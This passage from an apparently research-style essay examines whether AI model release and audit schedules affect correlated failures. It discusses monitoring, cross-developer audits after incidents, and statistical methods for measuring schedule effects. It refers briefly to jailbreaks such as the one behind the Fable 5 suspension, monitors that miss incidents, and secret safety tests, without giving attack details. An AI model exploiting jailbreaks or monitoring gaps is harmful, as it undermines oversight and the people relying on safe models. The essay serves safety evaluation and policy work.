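The true chance was probably lower for some faults, because a small group of trusted partners uses a model less than the public does and has less reason to attack it. The right length for a preview also varies by fault. The US government acted on the Fable 5 jailbreak within three days of the model's release, so even a short preview might have caught it if the right people had access. The Irregular fault lasted about six months, and a preview long enough to catch faults like that would last longer than many models stay at the frontier.

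OpenAI's preview delayed only one company's product, so no one had to decide which rival should go first. But it helped other developers only if someone told them what the partners found.

### Continuous monitoring

As tests become more frequent, the schedule matters less. With weekly checks, a common fault lasts an average of 3.5 days on a simultaneous schedule and 1.75 days on a staggered one. Saving less than two days wouldn't justify much effort to coordinate dates. With annual audits, the difference is three months.

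Monitoring also avoids the problem of deciding who goes first, and it doesn't delay launches unless a law requires a trial period beforehand. Companies can set up their own monitors without discussing launch dates with rivals.

A monitor usually detects a fault only when something triggers the fault. A latent fault may leave no trace in ordinary use, so someone still has to look for it with unusual prompts or conditions. Monitors can also miss incidents, as one that Anthropic tried did with the Mythos 5 incident. If every company monitors differently, their incident counts won't be comparable, and a developer with a better monitor could report more problems and look less safe.

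### Audits after another developer's incident

Developers could adopt the nuclear rule almost directly. When one of them finds a serious fault, the others would have to check for it within a fixed time. The rule doesn't require a timetable, a launch order or a delay for models that turn out to be sound. It also makes up for one weakness of staggered audits, since nobody has to wait months for the next scheduled audit to check for the fault.

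The number of checks could grow quickly. If five developers each report six incidents a year, each developer has to follow up on 24 incidents from its rivals. If one in twenty of those incidents involves a fault the developer shares, only about one of its checks a year will find a fault. A quick first check would keep the workload down. For a jailbreak, a developer could try the same prompt on its own models the same day and call in an outside auditor only if the prompt worked. For a broken test environment, it could inspect the network settings.

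A narrow check may still miss a related fault. When Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts in July, it wasn't looking specifically for Irregular's open connection. If the rule had required it to look only for a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, it might not have found the connection. Developers would need to look for similar causes as well as identical incidents.

The rule would also change what developers want to report. A company may keep quiet about a fault that would embarrass it, or report a trivial one to make work for its competitors. An evaluator or government office that received the reports privately could decide which justified a wider check and pass on the technical details without naming the company. Sharing information this way is also probably legally safer than agreeing on dates.

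Responding to a common fault needs as much care as searching for one. A nuclear plant can shut down if both generators have failed, because other plants can usually supply the electricity. But if officials suspended every AI model vulnerable to the same jailbreak on the same day, customers would lose their main model and their fallback together. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 19 days, but its users could turn to other companies' models. When several models share a fault, it may be safer to restrict the dangerous function in all of them, or to suspend and repair them one at a time. Leaving some models in service is sensible only if the fault would do less harm than suspending them all.

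## How an effect of schedules could be measured

The comparison of test schedules relies on assumed failure rates. To measure the effect of release or audit dates on real AI models, researchers would have to estimate how much the chance of a joint failure would change if the same two models had different dates but the same data, methods and evaluators.

For a given pair of models, let Y(g) be 1 if they fail jointly when their releases are g weeks apart, and 0 if they don't. The effect of releasing models together instead of 12 weeks apart is then

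average of Y(0) − average of Y(12),

with both averages taken over the same pairs. Nobody can observe both numbers for any pair, because each pair has only one real gap. Researchers have to compare different pairs and make sure that they are alike in everything else that matters.

The effect of schedules depends on the kind of joint failure. Delaying the release of a finished model changes which inputs it fails on only if the developer uses the time to test or repair it. General-knowledge quizzes are therefore a poor place to look for an effect of schedules. Jailbreaks are better, because evaluators search for them and developers can fix them before launch. Schedules can also affect whether two models fail in the same period, even if neither model is changed, because moving a launch changes the weeks in which both are new.

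### Why a raw comparison misleads

The diagram shows two reasons why models released close together might fail together.

```
Developers train at about the same time ──→ Releases close together
                 │                                     │
                 ↓                                     ↓
     Similar data and methods           Hurried tests, little time to learn
                 │                                     │
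                 └──────────→ Joint failure ←──────────┘
```

Only the route on the right is an effect of the schedule, but a raw comparison of close and distant releases combines both routes.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 pairs of models released together and 1,000 released apart, and that releasing two models together raises their chance of joint failure by one percentage point. But most of the pairs released together also share much of their training data.

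| | Released together | Released apart |
|---|---|---|
| Much shared data | 5% of 800 pairs | 4% of 200 pairs |
| Little shared data | 2% of 200 pairs | 1% of 800 pairs |
| All pairs | 4.4% | 1.6% |

The apparent effect in the bottom row is 2.8 points, nearly three times the true effect. Comparing pairs within each of the first two rows gives the true effect.

Researchers can also control for too much. If same-day launches leave an evaluator with fewer hours per model, that lost time is part of how the schedule causes harm. A study that compared only models with equal testing time would exclude that part of the schedule's effect.

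### A study of model pairs

Researchers could start with the regression that Kim and colleagues ran on pairs of models, and add the gap between release dates. Kim and colleagues have published their code and data, and most developers announce their release dates. The equation would be roughly:

shared failures = a + b × (release gap) + c × (same developer) + d × (same base model) + e × (accuracy of the two models) + f × (gap between training cut-offs) + h × (same evaluator) + k × (average release date) + error.

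The number of interest is b. If it is negative, models released further apart share fewer failures than otherwise similar models released close together.

The outcome could be the share of a common set of safety tests that both models fail. Some tests should use jailbreaks that became public between the two launches, because the later developer could have learned from those. Others should use secret jailbreaks, which a developer could fix only by finding them itself. If a release gap reduced shared failures on the public jailbreaks but not on the secret ones, that would suggest learning from rivals rather than more thorough testing. Researchers would have to test each model within days of its launch, since developers keep patching models afterwards. They should also repeat each test, because a model's answers vary. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across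 Language Models* ran every question five times on each model and compared all 25 combinations of answers for each pair of models.

Models released together tend to have similar training cut-offs, the dates after which their training data contains nothing new. They therefore lack information about the same events, and their errors could match for that reason even if their release dates had no effect. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six models' forecasts of more than 1,100 events before their cut-offs and about as many after. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 for the earlier events and 0.62 for the later ones, probably because models that lack information about an event make similar guesses about how often such events happen. The simplest remedy is to use test questions that don't depend on recent events.

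Controlling for cut-offs makes b harder to estimate. If the release gap and the cut-off gap have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of b is about 2.3 times what it would be if the gaps were uncorrelated. The most informative pairs would be models with similar cut-offs and very different release dates, such as a model that its developer launched promptly and one that its developer held back.

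The equation includes the average release date because all models may be growing more or less alike over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the one proposed here. The researchers gave 68 models from 12 providers open-ended prompts, such as asking for unusual uses of a shoe, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. They sorted the models into nine groups by release date and compared models from different providers within each group. On the unusual-uses task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On a broader set of prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

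That is a trend over time, not an effect of the gap between two releases. All the pairs came from the same group, so the study can't compare close releases with distant ones. Patel and colleagues treat the release date as a stand-in for changes in data and training, and warn that they couldn't account for distillation or shared training data.

Even whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that on three measures, models became less like one another between 2024 and 2026. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" and scored how unusual each model's answers were. He warned that pooling companies could create a false trend if more of the later models came from companies whose models are more conventional. Within companies, later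 models tended to give more conventional answers, but he found no general trend after allowing for differences between the larger and smaller models in a range. Researchers who study schedules should therefore choose their measure before they see the results, or they could pick whichever one supports their view.

Parikh's results also show that a shared date doesn't make models identical. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day, but Sol's answers were clearly more unusual than Luna's. None of the one-word answers was wrong, though, so the differences may not carry over to failures.

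Another difficulty is that a rule on schedules would probably move launches by only weeks or months, so a real effect could be too small to detect. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) looked at one company's models over a few months and found that newer models agreed with each other as much as older ones did, but it notes that a few months is too short to rule out a trend over years. An effect might also appear only once the gap between launches is long enough for a developer to find out about a rival's fault and fix its own. Researchers could allow for this by estimating separate effects for gaps of under a week, one to four weeks, one to three months, and longer.

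Finally, the researchers would have to decide whether to adjust for how hard each test is. Jo and colleagues showed that this adjustment can hide a fault that every model shares, so it would be best to report the results with and without the adjustment.

### Pairs that share a model

A set of 71 models forms 2,485 pairs, but these are not independent observations, because each model appears in 70 of them. An unusual weakness in one model affects all 70 of its pairs, and a standard regression would count it as 70 separate pieces of evidence.

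Political scientists have the same problem with pairs of countries, because a new leader in one country can change its relations with all the others. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, worked out a correction. In a regression with one explanatory variable, let x be a pair's release gap minus the average gap, and let e be the pair's error, meaning the part of its shared failures that the regression doesn't explain. The corrected variance of b is

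(Σ x²e² + Σ x x′ e e′) / (Σ x²)².

The first sum covers every pair, and the second covers every combination of two different pairs that share a model, with x′ and e′ belonging to the second pair. A standard estimate leaves out the second sum. If pairs that share a model tend to have similar gaps and similar errors, that sum is large and positive, and leaving it out makes the result look much more certain than it is.

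In simulations, Aronow and colleagues found that standard methods greatly understated the uncertainty. They built each pair's error from three random parts of equal size, one for each member and one for the pair itself. With those proportions, an average over the 2,485 pairs is only as precise as an average over 53 independent pairs. An average over the 60,726 pairs in Kim and colleagues' larger dataset would be only as precise as one over about 261 independent pairs. The loss of precision would be smaller if each AI model's own part of the error were smaller. Giving each model its own baseline in the regression would also reduce the problem.

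Kim and colleagues appear to have treated their pairs as independent. Their 2.2-point estimate for a shared developer had a standard error of about 0.5. If the correct standard error were three times as large, the estimate could easily be due to chance.

Another remedy is to resample whole models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* did this 2,000 times, each time drawing 38 models at random from its 38, with repeats allowed, and recalculating its result from every pair of different models in the draw. The link between similar writing and shared errors was clearly distinguishable from zero on only four of the ten groups of tests.

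Aronow and colleagues' correction became reliable with about 50 to 100 units. There are enough AI models for that, but models from the same company are also alike, and there are only about a dozen frontier developers. If the units should be companies rather than models, neither method has enough data.

### Delays for outside reasons

A regression can control only for what researchers can measure, and developers rarely publish their training data. A natural experiment might avoid this problem. If a fire at a data centre delayed one model by two months, researchers could compare its joint failures with those of similar models that launched on time. For the comparison to be fair, four assumptions have to hold:

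- The reason for the delay has nothing to do with how likely the model is to fail.
- The event affects failures only by changing the date. A fire that also destroyed test results would not qualify.
- Without the delay, the model would have failed together with its rivals about as often as the models in the comparison did.
- Rivals don't change their own dates or models in response.

The government restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026 don't work as natural experiments because they fail the first assumption, even though officials rather than the developers imposed the delays. As the Center for AI Safety reported, officials acted on Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, and similar concerns about hacking apparently prompted the request to OpenAI.

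A delay caused by a safety finding can't be used to measure the effect of schedules, because the delayed models were already more likely to fail. Suppose one model in five has a weakness that gives it a 10% chance of a serious failure, while the others have a 2% chance. Officials identify half of the weak models and delay them, but nobody uses the delay to fix anything, so it doesn't change the risk. On average, 10% of the delayed models fail, compared with 2.9% of the rest, so the delay appears to have more than tripled the risk.

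The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the government on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. If Fable 5 had fewer failures afterwards, the new system might be the reason, and Anthropic could have installed it without changing any other model's launch date. The restrictions on the two models also overlapped, so neither model can serve as an unaffected comparison for the other.

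These delays might still be useful for studying faults unrelated to hacking. A jailbreak for finding software vulnerabilities probably has little bearing on whether a model gives wrong drug doses, so for medical errors the delay was closer to random. But OpenAI's delay lasted only 13 days, and two models are far too few to support a conclusion.

The way regulators schedule reviews and audits may offer better opportunities. If a government office reviewed models one at a time in order of arrival, a long queue would delay some models for reasons unrelated to their safety. If Illinois turns out to set one deadline for all its audits, researchers could compare developers just above the law's size threshold with those just below it. A regulator could also assign audit months by lottery, which would satisfy the first assumption by design. But with only a dozen or so developers, researchers would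 need many years to detect a modest effect, even with a perfect lottery.

### Whether incidents cluster

Another approach is to ignore pairs and look at when failures happen. If incidents are independent and equally likely at any time, the number per month follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Counts with a larger variance are overdispersed, meaning the incidents are more bunched than would be expected by chance.

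Suppose the monthly incident counts over a year are 0, 1, 0, 0, 4, 1, 0, 0, 1, 5, 0 and 0. The mean is 1 and the variance is 2.9. If 12 independent incidents fell at random over 12 months, the counts would be at least this uneven about once in 400 years.

That would be good evidence of bunching but not of a schedule effect. Developers may have had more models in service in the two bad months, one failure may have caused others, or an outside event may have affected many systems at once. Researchers who study company defaults use models that separate some of these explanations:

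1. In a shared-risk model, failures bunch only because some periods are worse than others, as in the earlier example of quiet and crowded testing. One common version draws a number y from a normal distribution in each period and gives every system the failure probability Φ(y), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
2. In a contagion model, some systems fail on their own, and each of these failures has a probability q of bringing down any other system. After k initial failures, each surviving system fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 0.1 and two initial failures, that is 19%.

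Shared risk and contagion can produce very similar yearly totals. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, compared models of the two using the credit-rating agency Moody's default records from 1920 to 2023. The shared-risk model alone fitted better than the contagion model alone. Adding contagion to the shared-risk model improved the fit substantially for companies overall and for those with low credit ratings, but the evidence was weaker for companies with high ratings. Mori had 104 years of data, with an average of 40 defaults a year among about 2,600 companies. AI has a few years of data and a dozen developers, so yearly totals couldn't distinguish the two models.

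Exact dates for individual companies help, but the result can still depend on how researchers describe each company's risk. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) estimated how each American company's risk of default changed with economic conditions between 1979 and 2004, then tested whether defaults were independent after allowing for those changes. It rejected independence. *Correlation in corporate defaults* (Lando and Nielsen, 2010) repeated the test on almost identical default histories but described each company's risk differently, and the evidence against independence disappeared. Lando and Nielsen argued that the test mainly detects badly described risks. An AI study that left out an important risk, such as a sudden rise in the number of users, could mistake its effect for an effect of the schedule.

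To look for a schedule effect in particular, researchers could estimate each model's failure rate as

(usual rate for a model of that age) × e^(cn),

where n is the number of rival models launched within two weeks of it. If c is 0.1, each additional rival launch raises the failure rate by about 10%. This separates the effect of a crowded calendar from the ordinary risk of being new. But models launched together would still go through their riskiest weeks together if c were zero, so c measures only part of the schedule's effect on failures in the same period.

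### When one report leads to others

All these methods need the dates when failures happened, but the public usually learns only the dates when developers disclosed them. In the Irregular case, one discovery led to the next, and the disclosures were closer together in time than the tests had been.

Dating incidents by when they were disclosed can make an overdispersion test show bunching that did not occur. Suppose four developers each have one incident in a year, in January, March, May and June, and all four go unnoticed at first. In August one developer discovers its incident and publishes it, and the other three search their records and publish theirs the same month. The ratio of variance to mean in the monthly counts is 0.7 using the months of the incidents, which shows no sign of bunching, and 4 using the months of disclosure.

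Drug regulators know this problem well because they rely on voluntary reports from doctors and patients. According to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*, French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a warning about it in 2001. Doctors may only have become better at recognising it. Voluntary reporting also misses about 95% of adverse reactions, so a search can find many that were never reported.

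*Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes three such biases. The notoriety effect is a rise in reports of a newly identified problem. The spillover effect is a rise in reports about similar drugs, much as one AI developer's disclosure can prompt its rivals to search. The Weber effect is a surge of reports soon after a drug goes on sale, followed by a decline. A similar surge for AI would be especially troublesome here, because if journalists and hackers pay most attention to new models, reports will cluster whenever launches do, even if the models fail at a constant rate.

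Recording when each failure occurred, was discovered and was disclosed would remove much of the bias. Recording what prompted the search would also help, because an incident found by a routine check is better evidence of timing than one a developer found after reading about a rival's. Even then, a developer that keeps transcripts for six months will find only incidents from the last six months, so its failures will seem to bunch in that period. After a serious disclosure, all developers would ideally search the same period by the same method and say so if they found nothing.

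### Too few serious incidents

Even with perfect records, the number of serious failures would be far too small. Suppose 1% of pairs released apart have a joint failure, and researchers want to know whether the figure is 2% for pairs released together. They want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number of independent pairs needed in each group is about

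(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided significance level of 5% and power of 80%. The square of their sum is 7.84, so the required sample is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 pairs in each group.

If no two pairs can share a model, 4,600 pairs require 9,200 models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together released 44 models in 2026 up to 18 November, enough for 22 such pairs. At that pace, the study would take nearly two centuries. Letting pairs share models would shorten it, but by much less than the increase in pairs suggests.

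The number of pairs needed falls quickly when failures are more common:

| Rate for pairs released apart | Rate for pairs released together | Independent pairs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |

Serious incidents probably belong near the top of the table, where studying frontier models is impractical. Schedules could therefore have a large enough effect on serious joint failures to matter, yet the effect could go undetected for as long as anyone is likely to look.

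Nuclear engineers also have to estimate risks from very few events, and with so little data, the choice of method can affect the estimate more than the failure record does. *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events* (Kelly and Hemphill, 1988) compared several of the engineers' methods on simulated data. The simplest divides the number of joint failures by the length of time, so five years without one give an estimate of zero. A common adjustment adds half a failure to the count, which gives 0.1 a year. Another popular method sometimes overestimated the risk by several orders of magnitude, and yet another could underestimate it when failures didn't follow its assumptions.

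Near misses would provide more data. In the third method, outside shocks arrive at a steady rate, and each shock has the same independent chance of making each component fail. For AI, a shock could be a newly published jailbreak. Suppose researchers try 50 jailbreaks on two models, and each works on each model 20% of the time. On average, two will work on both. If researchers knew only about those two double failures, the expected number could plausibly be from 0.2 to 7. If they also knew about the jailbreaks that worked on one model or neither, they could estimate the 20% success rate from 100 attempts and narrow the range to between 0.7 and 4.

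That gain depends on the attacks working independently on the two models, which they may not do if the models have the same faults. Nuclear engineers found that the original method underestimated how often all components failed together, so they added "lethal" shocks to it, which disable every component at once. An AI study would need an equivalent for jailbreaks that work on every model. Schedules might also affect near misses and accidents differently.

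Running the same few thousand safety tests on every new model at launch would provide the most data at the lowest cost. Researchers could then precisely measure the failures each pair of models shares, including those too rare to show up as incidents. However, more tests can't replace more models. Aronow and colleagues similarly argue that in data on countries, the number of countries matters more than the number of years. Evaluators would also have to keep some tests secret for years so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

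Incident databases could supply the missing dates and causes, but they would also need to record how much each model was used. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* notes that the US government's database of drug side effects has no reliable count of how many people took each drug, so nobody can calculate the rate of harm from it. AI developers are better placed because they can count how often their models run. Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests found incidents in about 4 runs per 100,000. Comparing this rate with other developers' rates in crowded and quiet months would require those developers to publish how many runs they searched as well as the incidents they found.
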